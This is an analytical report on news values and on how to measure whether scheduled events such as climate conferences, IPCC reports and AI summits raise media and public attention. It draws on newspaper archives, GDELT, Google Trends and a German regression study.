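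Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 stories that led news pages of Britain's *Sun*, *Daily Mail* and *Daily Telegraph* in March 1999. Clarity was the most common factor, but it may have come from the reporters, who learn to write clear openings, rather than from the events. They replaced the twelve factors with ten news values. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, tested those ten on 711 page leads from ten British newspapers in November 2014 and extended the list to fifteen.

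The values that matter most for scheduled risk events are these:

- Surprise is anything unexpected or unusual, or a striking contrast.
- Conflict covers arguments, splits, strikes and wars.
- Bad news means death, injury, defeat or loss.
- Magnitude means that a story involves many people, a large possible impact or something extreme.
- Famous people fall into two groups on the list, the "power elite" of powerful individuals and organisations, and celebrities.
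- Images include photographs, video and data that would make a good graphic.
- Follow-up means that the subject is already in the news.
- Exclusivity means that the outlet produced the story itself or got it first.

Bad news appeared in 62% of the 2014 page leads, surprise in 49%, follow-up in 31%, the power elite in 30% and magnitude in 23%. Harcup and O'Neill added conflict, images and exclusivity to the list after reading the stories, so those have no percentages. Outlets differed, with the power elite featuring in 33 of the *Guardian*'s 73 stories but only six of the *Sun*'s 66. A summit of ministers may therefore interest one newspaper and not the other.

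Readers' choices differed from editors' choices too. Among 25 of the news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014, only three featured the power elite, while 17 had some entertainment value. The sample is small, and sharing an article is different from searching for a subject, but the result gives some reason to expect that the presence of ministers will increase press coverage of a summit more than public curiosity about it.

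### The trouble with a consensus report

In a consensus report, such as those of the IPCC or the International AI Safety Report, the authors, and sometimes governments, have to agree on the text. On the news-value account, such reports struggle to get coverage because much of what makes them credible also makes them dull.

On this view, scheduled reports have little news value partly because they are predictable. Outsiders know roughly when a report is due, and specialists have already seen most of the findings because the report reviews existing research. Its authors also settle their disagreements before publication, which makes it less newsworthy if, as Galtung and Ruge expected, foreign news emphasises conflict and neglects conciliation. Press coverage of the IPCC's quarrel over its timetable fits their expectation rather well.

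Careful authors also hedge, and Galtung and Ruge thought an event with several possible meanings was less likely to become news than one with a single clear meaning. Ambiguity may matter less than they supposed, because Harcup and O'Neill found many plainly worded stories about ambiguous events, such as NATO's bombing of Serbia. If reporters can write as plainly about a hedged scientific report, hedging may harm the accuracy of coverage more than the amount.

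A consensus report is long and takes years to write, while a daily newspaper reports what has happened since its last issue. Galtung and Ruge give the example of a dam, whose construction goes unnoticed until the inauguration. A launch can likewise draw attention to a report, but reporters then have only a day or so to read hundreds of pages.

Consensus reports have some advantages as news, since many of them bring bad news on a large scale. Galtung and Ruge also thought that editors notice what they already expect, and that the best candidates for news are surprises within a familiar story. A climate report whose findings are worse than the last one's in one unexpected respect would be an example.

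The calendar view also has some support from researchers who study news values. The linguist Allan Bell, whose work Harcup and O'Neill review, argued that journalists are more likely to cover events they can schedule in advance. Harcup and O'Neill found that only 276 of the 1,276 page leads in their 1999 sample, or 22%, had anything unexpected about them, so even a prominent story does not have to be surprising. They thought the share might be low because so much reporting follows the news diary and events arranged for the press.

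### What organisers can and cannot arrange

Organisers can add some of the features that make a scheduled report newsworthy. They can reduce a complicated judgement to a single number, which reporters can put in a headline and compare with last year's. They can also invite a famous guest or provide something to photograph. Harcup and O'Neill thought that a good picture combined with royalty or a leading celebrity almost guaranteed coverage. The Doomsday Clock has both a number and an image, while treaty review conferences usually have neither.

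A deadline works differently because it makes failure possible. If governments have to agree by Friday night, reporters can write on Thursday about who is blocking the deal and on Saturday about whether the talks have collapsed. Organisers can also offer one newspaper an interview or an early look at the findings, though its competitors may then lose interest.

These devices have drawbacks. Galtung and Ruge worried that ceremonies attended by important people would give readers a false idea of how progress happens, because the slow work of less important people would go unreported. A celebrity may also draw articles about the celebrity, so coverage of the event would rise without readers learning much about the risk.

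Surprise is much harder to arrange, because organisers can keep a result secret until the launch but cannot honestly make it more startling than it is.

Organisers also cannot control competing news. Galtung and Ruge expected editors to lower their standard for foreign stories when little else was happening abroad, and to raise it when much was. Planners can schedule around a general election but not around an unexpected war. The IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts came out four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Luck can also help a story, as when a planned one falls through at the last minute and editors bring back one they had discarded, which Harcup and O'Neill mention.

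### Explaining coverage after the fact

Critics object that news values are too easy to find once a story has appeared. Galtung and Ruge's list counts both an event's fit with expectations and its unexpectedness in its favour. Someone can therefore explain heavy coverage of a summit by its famous guests, and light coverage by its lack of surprise. Rosengren (1974), in *International News*, argued that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove, although parts of it could be tested. Galtung published a reply.

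Rosengren also complained that most tests neglected evidence from outside the media. Galtung and Ruge had tested their ideas on 1,262 newspaper cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They found, for instance, that ordinary people tended to appear in more negative stories than leaders did, and took this as a sign that an event involving unimportant people has to be worse to get into the paper. But perhaps worse things happened to ordinary people during those crises. The cuttings cannot settle this because they include none of the events that editors rejected. The 62% figure for bad news in British page leads has the same weakness, since nobody knows how much bad news was in the rejected stories. Galtung and Ruge admitted that their article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates" that the factors exist.

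A further difficulty is that journalists may supply the news value themselves. In *Delving into the Discourse*, Bednarek and Caple (2017) point out that Galtung and Ruge treated an event as either having a factor or not. Yet the *Daily Mail* presented Britain's new minimum wage in 1999 as bad news for both employers and workers, though another newspaper could have called it good news for either. Harcup and O'Neill came to agree with the media scholar John Hartley that news values may explain how journalists cover a story better than why they chose it.

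The best reply to these critics is to predict coverage before the event. Spangher and colleagues came close to this in the San Francisco study. They trained a language model on coverage up to the end of 2020 and had it pick the ten proposals at each later meeting that the *Chronicle* was most likely to cover. The picks included 64% of the proposals that the newspaper covered, whereas ten random picks from 50 or 60 proposals would include about 17% to 20%. Some of the model's information came from the meeting itself, such as how long members discussed a proposal. Using only information available beforehand, the model still picked 52% of the covered proposals.

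This is good evidence that an editor's choices follow a pattern, but weaker evidence for any particular list of news values, because the model learned from past coverage and was not designed to look for conflict or surprise. The newspaper didn't cover most of the proposals the model picked, which was unavoidable because it covered three at most. The model did worst on COVID-19, which was a sudden shock.

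People do not agree very well on newsworthiness. For *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025), a study of software for finding stories, Hagar, Silver and colleagues had three people rate the newsworthiness of 75 examples of AI use in newsrooms from 1 to 5. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models came within one point of the human average 72% to 92% of the time, but this is a loose test, since always answering 3 would be within a point of any average from 2 to 4. In a one-week trial, a model came within a point of a working reporter's rating for only 47% of a small sample.

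### A score to write down beforehand

Because people disagree so much about fine gradations, a usable score should rest on yes-or-no questions about facts anyone can check. The questions below use the eight news values defined above and add back Galtung and Ruge's criterion of clarity, because a single number is one of the easiest things for organisers to provide. Each yes earns one point, for a total from 0 to 9.

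| Feature | Question to answer a week before the event | Can organisers arrange it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Do informed people disagree in public about what the result will be? | No |
| Conflict | Has a government, company or well-known person promised to oppose it? | Partly, with a deadline |
| Bad news | Will the main announcement concern deaths, losses or a growing danger? | No |
| Magnitude | Will it give a figure for the people harmed or at risk? | Partly, if the evidence allows |
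| Famous people | Will somebody whom most readers could name take part? | Yes |
| Images | Will there be something to film besides speeches and a document? | Yes |
| Follow-up | Has the risk been in the headlines during the past fortnight? | No |
| Exclusivity | Has one outlet published a leak or an interview of its own? | Partly, at some cost |
| Clear result | Will the result fit in a headline as one number or one decision? | Often |

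Two people should answer the questions separately, settle their differences and write down the total before any coverage of the event appears. The total has to leave out competing news, because nobody knows a week ahead what else will happen. The scorers can record competing news afterwards, using a rule fixed in advance, such as whether another story led most national front pages that day.

Suppose a group of scientists publishes a report on antibiotic resistance every November. In the first year they announce that deaths have risen and give a figure, which earns one point for bad news and one for magnitude. In the second year they do the same, but a large country also refuses to endorse the text, an actor who nearly died of an infection speaks at the launch, and the scientists lead with a single index number. These three additions raise the news-value score from 2 to 5. If news value decides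 coverage, the second report should get much more of it, whereas coverage should be roughly equal in both years if the fixed date is what matters.

Scorers should count the follow-up question separately, because a yes often means that a shock has just happened. If that question alone predicts coverage, the evidence favours the view that shocks drive attention, and adding it to the total would wrongly credit the other news values. Scorers also have to include every instalment of a series, especially the forgotten ones, or they will repeat the mistake of studying only published stories.

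Giving every feature the same weight is a guess, and the *Guardian* and the *Sun* would clearly weight famous politicians differently. So scores are safest for comparing reports or summits in the same series, covered by the same set of outlets. A climate conference and an AI summit that both score 5 may not get the same amount of coverage.

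## How to tell whether an event caused a rise in attention

Measuring how much attention an event drew requires estimating both how much coverage or searching there was and how much there would have been without the event. People often publish the first estimate as if it were enough. *COP31 : jamais la radio et la télévision n'ont aussi peu parlé d'environnement* (Torrente, 2026), a report for the French association QuotaClimat, said that television and radio coverage of the environment was 38% lower during COP31 than during COP28, three years earlier. If broadcasters had also cut environmental coverage by 38% in ordinary weeks, COP31 would have raised coverage by the same proportion as COP28 did.

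### Newspaper archives

The simplest method is to search a newspaper archive for a keyword and count the articles. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), a research group led from the University of Colorado Boulder, does this every month using LexisNexis, ProQuest and Factiva. It searches for "climate change" or "global warming", with slightly different terms in some countries.

MeCCO's figures are raw counts, not adjusted for how much each newspaper publishes. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026) cites a MeCCO figure showing that climate coverage fell 14% globally in 2025, but some of that fall may come from newspapers publishing less. MeCCO also counts an opinion column that mentions climate change once the same as a long investigation.

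Searching for only two terms is another weakness. In Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025), James Painter of the Reuters Institute points out that British articles about the "net zero" target sometimes contain neither. Rogelio Fernández Reyes, a member of the MeCCO group, commented there that adding terms such as "climate crisis" and "greenhouse gases" changed the Spanish count by 11.9% between 2000 and 2024.

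The set of outlets changes too. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) monitored 74 sources in 38 countries according to its *World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change* (2018), and 127 sources in 58 countries according to *World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2004-2026* (Aoyagi, Appelgren and colleagues, 2026). The global total can therefore grow because researchers added newspapers without filling in their earlier years. MeCCO also tracks more titles in some countries than in others, so *Press coverage of climate change analysed by country* (Majid, 2021) compares countries by the average number of articles per title. Archives also have gaps. The one used in Carbon Brief's *How we track UK newspaper coverage of climate change* leaves out the *Financial Times*, which would matter a good deal in a study of AI.

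Dividing the number of articles on a risk by each outlet's total output corrects for newspapers publishing fewer articles overall. Climate Matters does this for six German news sites, where climate change made up 0.9% of articles in the first quarter of 2026, down from 2.3% in 2019. The share still depends on which keywords are used to find the articles.

### GDELT and Media Cloud

The GDELT Project (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) monitors online news around the world and machine-translates 65 languages into English. Its search tool plots matching articles as a percentage of all the articles it monitored in the same period, according to the project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* (2017). An article can match if a phrase appears anywhere in it, but researchers can remove many passing mentions by requiring a word to appear at least, say, three times.

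It is harder to know what coverage GDELT's percentage is based on. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) judged that American media were over-represented in GDELT and could not tell whether the project had any particular quality checks. *Two Tales of the World* (Kwak and An, 2016) compared GDELT with a rival database, Event Registry, and found large differences in scale and sources. In one ten-day sample, the two databases' top ten sources did not overlap at all, according to the ONS. Yet the databases gave very similar pictures of which countries were in the news, so GDELT is probably more reliable for broad patterns than for exact levels.

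GDELT also has a separate database of events. According to the ONS, the database's article count for an event covers only the 15-minute update in which the event first appeared. The count excludes all follow-up stories, so it can't be used to measure how long attention lasted.

GDELT's results are also hard to check, because publishers revise articles and reuse web addresses. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot easily reproduce the records without GDELT's own software and the exact texts it processed.

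Media Cloud, an open-source archive built by academic researchers, counts the stories that match a query within a chosen collection of outlets and can show them as a share of all the collection's stories. One advantage over GDELT is that the user knows which outlets are included. But Media Cloud collects stories automatically from each site, and when a site changes its feeds, its stories may drop out for a while. A study should therefore check each outlet's weekly total before interpreting a fall in coverage.

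### Searches and page views

Google Trends measures a term's share of all searches in a given place and period, not the number of searches. It rescales the shares so that the highest point in the request equals 100. Every term therefore peaks at 100 when looked up alone. An AI summit and the Doomsday Clock could both peak at 100 even if one drew 40 times as many searches as the other.

Researchers can compare terms across separate Google Trends requests by including a common reference term, such as "umbrella", in each one and using the same country and dates. Suppose the reference term peaks at 100 and the summit at 10 in one request. In another, the Clock peaks at 100 and the reference term at 25. The summit reached a tenth of the reference term's peak and the Clock reached four times that peak, so the Clock's peak was 40 times the summit's. Google also works from a sample of searches, so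 identical requests on different days can give slightly different results. It rounds to whole numbers, which makes small peaks unreliable. Averaging several downloads helps a little.

Wikipedia publishes the actual number of daily page views for each article, so researchers can compare the figures directly, but they can't tell from them why people opened a page. A link from Wikipedia's front page can raise views without any outside event, and automated visits are difficult to remove completely. An article about a new summit may not exist until the summit is under way, so there may be no earlier views to compare against. Established articles, such as the one on existential risk from AI, are more useful, ideally with their views measured as a share of all views of that language edition.

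### The German newspaper study

With a reliable weekly series, a researcher still has to estimate how much coverage there would have been without the event. The fullest attempt to do this for a risk with scheduled events is Lochner and colleagues' study of German newspapers. It covers nine outlets, including the regional *Hamburger Abendblatt* and the weekly *Die Zeit*, and 90,515 of its 8,664,773 articles contain at least one term from a list of climate words.

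That is 1.04% of all the articles, whereas the average weekly share is 1.56%, probably because the weekly average weights each outlet equally, however much it publishes, and *Die Zeit* writes about the climate more often (2.79%) than the *Abendblatt* (0.66%).

The main equation, slightly condensed, is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
CC_{j,w} ={}& \sum_{l=-3}^{5}\big(\alpha_l HG_{w-l}+\beta_l PG_{w-l}+\gamma_l C_{w-l}+\delta_l G_{w-l}\\
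&\qquad+\zeta_l I_{w-l}+\theta_l L_{w-l}+\kappa_l M_{w-l}\big)\\
&+X_w+\sum_{i=0}^{4}\tau_{j,i}T_{i,w}+\eta_y+\nu_j+\varepsilon_{j,w}
\end{aligned}
$$

- $CC_{j,w}$ is the percentage of newspaper $j$'s articles in week $w$ that mention climate change.
- $HG$, $PG$, $C$, $G$, $I$, $L$ and $M$ stand for German heat waves, extreme rainfall in Germany, COPs, G7 or G8 summits, IPCC publications, German climate laws and climate protests. Each equals 1 in a week when such an event happened and 0 otherwise. For a COP, only the opening week gets a 1.
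- $l$ is the number of weeks since the event, from three weeks before it to five weeks after.
- The Greek letters in front of the events are the estimated effects, in percentage points. For example, $\gamma_0$ is the effect of a COP in its opening week and $\gamma_{-1}$ its effect the week before.
- $X_w$ stands for a set of controls, including heat and rain abroad, storms, floods, wildfires, elections and climate-related Nobel Prizes.
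- $T_{i,w}$ are Chebyshev polynomials, a family of smooth curves. The weights $\tau_{j,i}$ let each newspaper have its own long-term trend.
- $\eta_y$ is a separate level for each year, which removes anything that affected a whole year, such as the pandemic.
- $\nu_j$ is a separate level for each newspaper, so that *Die Zeit*'s constant interest in the climate does not distort the result.
- $\varepsilon_{j,w}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

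The printed equation has $w+l$ where the version above has $w-l$. Read literally, $w+l$ would make positive values of $l$ refer to events that had not happened yet, but in the article's text they are weeks after the event.

In effect, the regression compares weeks with an event to other weeks in the same newspaper and year, adjusting for the other events. It estimates nine weekly effects for each of the seven kinds of event, 63 in all.

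### What the study found

The climate attention ratio is the event's effect on all climate coverage in the week it happens, divided by its effect on coverage of the event itself. A ratio above 1 means the event also prompted climate articles that did not mention it, while a ratio below 1 means some articles about the event did not mention the climate.

The table gives effects in percentage points. The last three columns show the effect in the week of the event for each decade.

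| Event | First week | Cumulative | Climate attention ratio | 1992–2001 | 2002–2011 | 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP | 0.80 | 2.6 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| IPCC publication | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.31 | None found | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Extreme rainfall | Under 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.62 | −0.25 (weak) | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| G7 or G8 summit | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.18 | None found | 0.79 |
| Heat wave | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.18 | None found | None found | 0.26 |
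| Climate protest | 0.17 | 0.49 | 3.34 | Too few | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| New climate law | 0.14 (weak) | 0.53 | 1.73 | None found | None found | 0.27 |

Rainfall's effect on coverage totalled 0.88 over two weeks. The effect was larger in the week after the event, so the first week accounts for less than half of that total. The G7 total is 0.27 for the summit week alone, or 0.40 including the week before, when the effect was only weakly significant.

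A newspaper that prints 1,000 articles a week publishes about 810 climate articles a year, and a COP adds only about 26 of them, or 3%. Two of the five weeks of raised coverage come after the conference closes, according to Jakob Lochner's own account in Springer Nature Communities, *Protests spark media attention about climate change*.

A German newspaper prints about six extra climate articles when an IPCC report comes out and two during a heat wave. Dividing these figures by the climate attention ratio, which is the number of extra climate articles per extra article about the event, gives about five extra articles on the IPCC report and 13 on the heat wave. A G7 summit brings about 16 articles on the summit and fewer than three extra ones that mention climate change. German newspapers cover hot weather and summits heavily, but usually as stories about something other than climate change.

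This is fairly good evidence for the calendar view. Scheduled events take the top two places, and COP coverage rises before the opening, as that view predicts. The IPCC effect is significant only in the release week and the week before it. The comparison even favored the shocks, because Lochner and colleagues tried several definitions of a heat wave and of extreme rain and used the ones with the strongest effects on coverage. They also cite earlier research on Australia, Germany and India, which found that COPs affected climate coverage in all three countries but extreme weather affected it only in Germany.

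A defender of the shock view could object that the study looks at rather ordinary shocks. It includes only 14 weeks of extreme rainfall in 32 years, and not all of them were disasters on the scale of the 2021 floods in western Germany. Their average effect is therefore weak evidence of how a disaster on that scale affects attention.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks. In the first week, the COP effect is 0.80 ± 0.13 and the IPCC effect 0.61 ± 0.12, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the total effect is clearly larger for COPs, partly because they last two weeks. The margins are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the nine newspapers as separate evidence when all nine were reacting to the same conference in the same week, alongside the same competing news. Adding newspapers would not increase the number of conferences, and there had been only 26 numbered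 COPs by the end of 2021.

How long an effect appears to last in the study depends partly on sample size, because the cumulative figure adds up consecutive weeks with a statistically significant effect, and small effects are easier to detect for frequent events. The four-week effect of protests may have been detected because there were many of them, while a similarly small effect after heavy rain would go undetected. Heat waves also had a significant effect in the fourth week. The article suggests that newspapers were looking back at temperature records, but about three of the 63 estimates would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

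### What the study cannot settle

The year effects and trend curves remove any slow rise in ordinary coverage, so the study supports the claim that events cause spikes in coverage but cannot test whether they raise its baseline level.

An average over all COPs also can't show whether the dull ones matter. An effect of 0.80 could mean that every conference added about 0.80 points, or that half of them added 1.6 and the rest nothing. Lochner and colleagues checked that no single event was responsible for their results, but the three views of attention differ on how much the effect varies from one conference to another. Testing that would require a separate estimate for each COP, compared with its news-value score and any recent shocks.

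The growth over the decades may partly reflect a higher baseline. An event that always raises climate coverage by half adds 0.5 points when the baseline is 1% and 1.5 points when it is 3%, so the COP effect of 1.4 points in the last decade may not mean that COPs now raise coverage by a larger proportion. A higher baseline cannot explain why G7 summits reduced climate coverage in the 1990s but increased it in the 2010s. Climate change had probably moved up the summits' agenda.

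### Things that look like an effect

**Season.** COPs usually take place in November or December, when MeCCO's counts also tend to peak. Newspapers might write more about the climate then for other reasons, such as the year's temperature records. Lochner and colleagues found much the same results after adding seasonal controls. But a regression can separate the conference from the season only by using unusual years, such as 1995 and 1996, when the COPs were in spring and summer, and 2020, when there was none.

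**Other events in the same week.** On 20 September 2019, Fridays for Future held a global climate strike, and the German government agreed a large package of climate measures on the same day. The study records a law only in the week when one of the two houses of parliament passed it. Unless another control covers the government's decision, the regression attributes some of the decision's effect on attention to the protest. Organisers also often schedule protests for dates when the climate will be in the news anyway.

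Controlling for foreign disasters is harder still. The study's indicator marks extreme rain somewhere outside Germany in 1,150 weeks, about 69% of the period, so it cannot explain much.

The week before a COP is a poor baseline because coverage has already risen in anticipation, so using it would understate how much the conference raised attention. The week before a shock doesn't have this problem unless forecasters saw the shock coming. The weeks before an unforeseeable shock are also a useful check on the method, because if coverage seems to rise during them, something is wrong with the estimate.

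The choice of keywords affects both ratios. The COP's ratio of 1.03 is partly a result of its name, because an article about a UN climate conference will almost always contain a climate word. The protest ratio of 3.34 needs more caution. An article counted as protest coverage only if it contained the name of a campaign group, a protest word and a climate word, so a story about schoolchildren marching for the climate that named no group counted only as climate coverage. This makes the denominator smaller and the ratio larger. The denominator is only about half an article per 1,000, so a slight change in the definition could change the ratio a lot.

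**Events that happen once.** A regression can estimate the effect of a COP from two dozen of them. With only one event, the variable that marks its week also captures the effect of anything else unusual that week, such as a war or a famous person's death. Having four AI summits helps only a little, particularly as the first fell in a week with other AI news.

### A test for AI events

By the end of 2026, there had been four AI summits, two full editions of the International AI Safety Report and a preliminary report from the UN AI panel. These seven events, of three kinds, are far too few for the German equation. A simpler approach is to measure how far coverage rose above its baseline around each event, then check how often it rises as much in ordinary weeks.

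Researchers would first choose a fixed list of outlets in several countries and count four things for each week: all articles, articles that mention AI, articles that mention both AI and a term from a list of risks, and articles that name the event. They should report every result as a share of all articles. They should also choose the risk terms beforehand and try a few alternative lists, because "safety" and "security" have many meanings. They can then calculate an AI version of the climate attention ratio by dividing the effect on AI-risk coverage by the effect on coverage of the event. Summits that also deal with investment and national competitiveness might well score low, as the G7 does on climate.

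The baseline could be the median of the seven weeks that end four weeks before the event. This leaves three weeks for anticipation, and using a median keeps one big product launch from distorting the figure. Suppose the baseline is 20 AI-risk articles per 1,000, and the count is 22 the week before a summit, 32 in the summit week, 26 and 21 in the next two weeks, and 20 after that. The spike is 12, the persistence is two weeks, and the total excess is 2 + 12 + 6 + 1, or 21 articles.

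The researchers would then repeat the calculation for every week since the start of 2023 that is not close to one of the seven events. Suppose there are 140 of these ordinary weeks and seven of them show an excess of 21 or more. A rise as big as the summit's then occurs in one ordinary week in 20, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the summit had an effect. To judge the four summits together, researchers can add their excesses and compare the sum with the sums for many random sets of four ordinary weeks.

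Someone who has not seen the coverage figures should also list model launches, computer break-ins and other AI news by date, using a fixed rule such as including every release or incident that a leading company announced. Researchers can then compare coverage around a summit that followed a shock with coverage in ordinary weeks that followed similar shocks. If coverage was no higher around the summit, the shock explains the rise better than the summit does.

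Comparing countries helps separate an event's effect from that of other news. If Swiss newspapers write much more about AI risk during the Geneva summit in June 2027 and Austrian newspapers do not, a worldwide AI story is an unlikely cause. But this comparison can only detect extra coverage in the host country, because a summit that raised coverage equally in both would produce no difference between them. The same event windows would work for Google searches, measured against a common reference term, and for views of established Wikipedia articles.

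The most useful test will be the UN AI panel's move from July to May. If the calendar creates attention, attention should be no higher than usual in July 2027 unless something else happens then. The Geneva summit follows a month after the May meeting, so researchers will need to decide beforehand how to divide the weeks between the two events, using the articles that name each one.

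## Climate conferences and the yearly pattern of climate coverage

The average climate conference raised coverage in German newspapers for about five weeks, starting shortly before it opened. A few conferences with heavy coverage may have raised that average while most got little, and Germany may not be typical. Evidence from other countries and individual conferences shows better how dependable the yearly rise is. It is also relevant to the harder question of whether thirty years of conferences have raised coverage in the rest of the year.

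### Conferences, weather and politics

Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2013), in *What drives media attention for climate change?*, studied two leading newspapers in each of Australia, Germany and India from 1996 to 2010. They calculated the share of each month's articles that mentioned climate change, then regressed these shares on possible causes drawn partly from Kingdon's three streams. The causes were temperatures, storms and floods, politics, scientific publications, campaign groups' activities, and cultural events such as film premieres.

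UN climate conferences and the activities of large campaign groups such as Greenpeace and WWF strongly raised coverage in all three countries studied, according to *Climate Change Coverage* (2013), a summary of the research on the European Journalism Observatory's website. Domestic politics also had a significant effect in Australia and Germany. Weather had an effect only in Germany, where floods raised coverage, though that result probably rests on a single disaster, the "flood of the century" in 2002. Among scientific publications, only IPCC reports had an effect, and only in Germany.

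Monthly figures may understate the effect of weather, though. A flood that gets heavy newspaper coverage for five days raises the monthly average much less than a two-week conference does. Lochner and colleagues used weekly figures and found effects of both heat and rain in Germany.

The result for campaign groups is hard to interpret because, as Schäfer and colleagues point out in their study of 27 countries, the groups concentrate much of their effort on the conference weeks. Months with a conference therefore usually have a lot of campaigning too, and with only about fifteen conferences in the period, a regression cannot separate the two effects very well. On the calendar view, they should not be separated, since prompting campaigns is part of what a conference does.

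The 27-country study covers the same years, with 152,125 articles from 37 newspapers. Native speakers helped develop the search terms, which were much broader than MeCCO's two phrases. Coverage rose and fell sharply everywhere, and many peaks came during COPs. The 2009 Copenhagen conference coincided with the highest peak or one of the highest. The conferences in Kyoto, The Hague, Bonn and Bali had similar effects across countries. Other climate events raised coverage in some countries, such as Ireland, but had little or no effect elsewhere.

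### The peaks since 2004

MeCCO has the longest worldwide series for later years. Its *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2024) ranks the 21 years from 2004 by amount of newspaper coverage. Coverage was higher in 2007, 2009, 2015, 2019 and 2021 than in the years on either side. Three of those years had the best-known conferences of the period, in Copenhagen (2009), Paris (2015) and Glasgow (2021).

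The other two peaks are harder to attribute to a conference. The Bali conference met in December 2007, but the IPCC had also published a full assessment that year and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore. Barkemeyer, Figge and colleagues (2017) note in *Media Coverage of Climate Change* that national studies usually find that coverage peaked in 2007, 2009 or both, and they link the 2007 peak to the prize. In 2019 the school strikes probably mattered more than the conference in Madrid.

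The 2015 Paris conference produced the treaty on which climate diplomacy still rests, yet 2015 surprisingly ranks only 11th of the 21 years for climate coverage, one place below 2010. A year's total is a poor measure of the attention a conference attracts, because most of the year's coverage appears at other times. In Germany, the average COP adds only about 3% to the year's climate articles, so one three times as big would add about a tenth. Much of the extra coverage in peak years must therefore come from the fifty weeks outside the conference.

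Monthly counts are more useful. The table shows how worldwide newspaper coverage changed around three recent conferences. The figures come from four MeCCO publications: *The sobering realization that we’re going completely in the wrong direction* (2021) and *The real mask-to-mask climate negotiations* (2021) for Glasgow, *Get ahead of the game* (2024) for Baku, and *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025) for Belém.

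| Month | Conference | Change from the month before | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Glasgow, from 31 October | +22% | +114% |
| November 2021 | Glasgow, to 12 November | About level | +81% |
| November 2024 | Baku | +24% | +10% |
| November 2025 | Belém | +23% | −24% |

October 2021 had the second-highest monthly climate coverage on record at the time, behind December 2009, when the Copenhagen conference met. Nearly all of the month fell before the Glasgow conference opened, so this fits the early rise that the calendar view predicts. Several organisations had timed their releases for the run-up. The International Energy Agency redesigned its yearly *World Energy Outlook* as a "guidebook" for the leaders going to Glasgow, and the UN Environment Programme published a report on how much coal, oil and gas countries still planned to extract. The MeCCO summary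 cites newspaper stories about both.

The comparisons with a year earlier need care. The Glasgow figures look better because the pandemic had postponed the 2020 conference, so the comparison is with a year that had none. The 2023 conference in Dubai opened on the last day of November, so Baku's 10% compares a conference month with a month that had only one day of conference.

Newspaper coverage of climate change rose by almost the same percentage in the months of the Baku and Belém conferences, but from very different starting points. MeCCO's *A crucial turning point* (2025) reports that coverage in October 2025 was 23% lower than in October 2024. On an index where October 2024 is 100, coverage was 124 in the month of the Baku conference, 77 the following October, and about 95 in the month of the Belém conference. Coverage therefore still rose for the 2025 conference, but to a lower level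 than in October 2024, when there was no conference.

Even that rise was not all due to the conference. In November 2025, typhoons hit the Philippines, and floods in Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Thailand killed more than 1,400 people.

Coverage did not rise in the United States. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who found 362 climate articles in five leading American newspapers that November, fewer than in any other month that year except May. He called this "pretty off pattern", since the late-year conferences often bring the year's highest coverage.

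Coverage was weak in France too at the next conference, in Antalya in 2026. Radio and television gave the environment 38% less coverage than during the Dubai conference, even though more than 3,600 media representatives covered the event. Press attendance is evidently a poor guide to how much people at home will see or hear.

### Why some conferences are bigger than others

Schäfer and colleagues thought the conference peaks probably came from the high stakes and the prominent politicians involved. Copenhagen came at the end of the two years governments had given themselves to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, and more than 100 heads of state and government came for the final days. Paris had to produce a new treaty, and Glasgow was the first conference at which countries had to come back with stronger pledges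 under it.

A deadline alone does not guarantee press attention. The Belém conference marked the next five-year round of pledges, but the American newspapers gave it little coverage. Mooney suggested that the Trump administration's decision to send nobody removed some possible storylines and made the conference feel less urgent, but he put more weight on a broader loss of interest in climate change.

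Having many leaders attend does not guarantee coverage either. *COP31 UN Climate Summit in Antalya, Türkiye* (Semblen, 2026), a page that collects news reports, put the number of expected leaders at 91. There was also open conflict at the talks. Russia and a group of developing countries refused any mention of fossil fuels in the main decision, while the European Union, Britain, Norway and small island states rejected a text without a plan to phase them out. The Turkish outlet Medyascope invited two reporters who had followed the talks to discuss whether the result was a historic failure (Heyse, 2026, *Gazetecilerin gözünden COP31*). On the news-value view, such a conference should get a lot of coverage. The low French figure is only weak evidence against that view, because the talks did not collapse until the end and French environmental coverage may already have been falling all year.

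The other common explanation for the size of the Copenhagen peak is the scandal known as Climategate. In November 2009, emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia appeared online, and opponents of climate policy claimed that they showed misconduct. The right-wing blogger Anthony Watts, whom MeCCO also quotes, says the 2009 peak was "clearly due to Climategate". He also says that his own site broke the story, so he has an interest in it seeming important. The record month was December, when the conference took place, but the scandal was only weeks old by then, and we cannot tell from monthly counts how much of the December coverage was about the emails.

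The evidence that conferences increase coverage is strongest for the host country. During the Bali conference, climate coverage in Indonesian newspapers was 3.2 times as high as in the six months before and after it. In the other countries that Schäfer and colleagues studied, it was 1.4 times as high on average. British coverage rose 48% to a record in October 2021, the month the Glasgow conference opened. Latin American coverage also rose 48% in November 2025, when Brazil hosted the conference in Belém, about twice the worldwide increase.

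Domestic politics can affect climate coverage more than hosting a conference does. Coverage in Australia rose 75% in October 2021, more than in Britain, the host, while the Australian government was reconsidering its climate targets under pressure from other countries. In Germany, coverage fell 26% that month, just after a federal election. Both changes suggest editors pay most attention to a conference when their own government has something to decide there.

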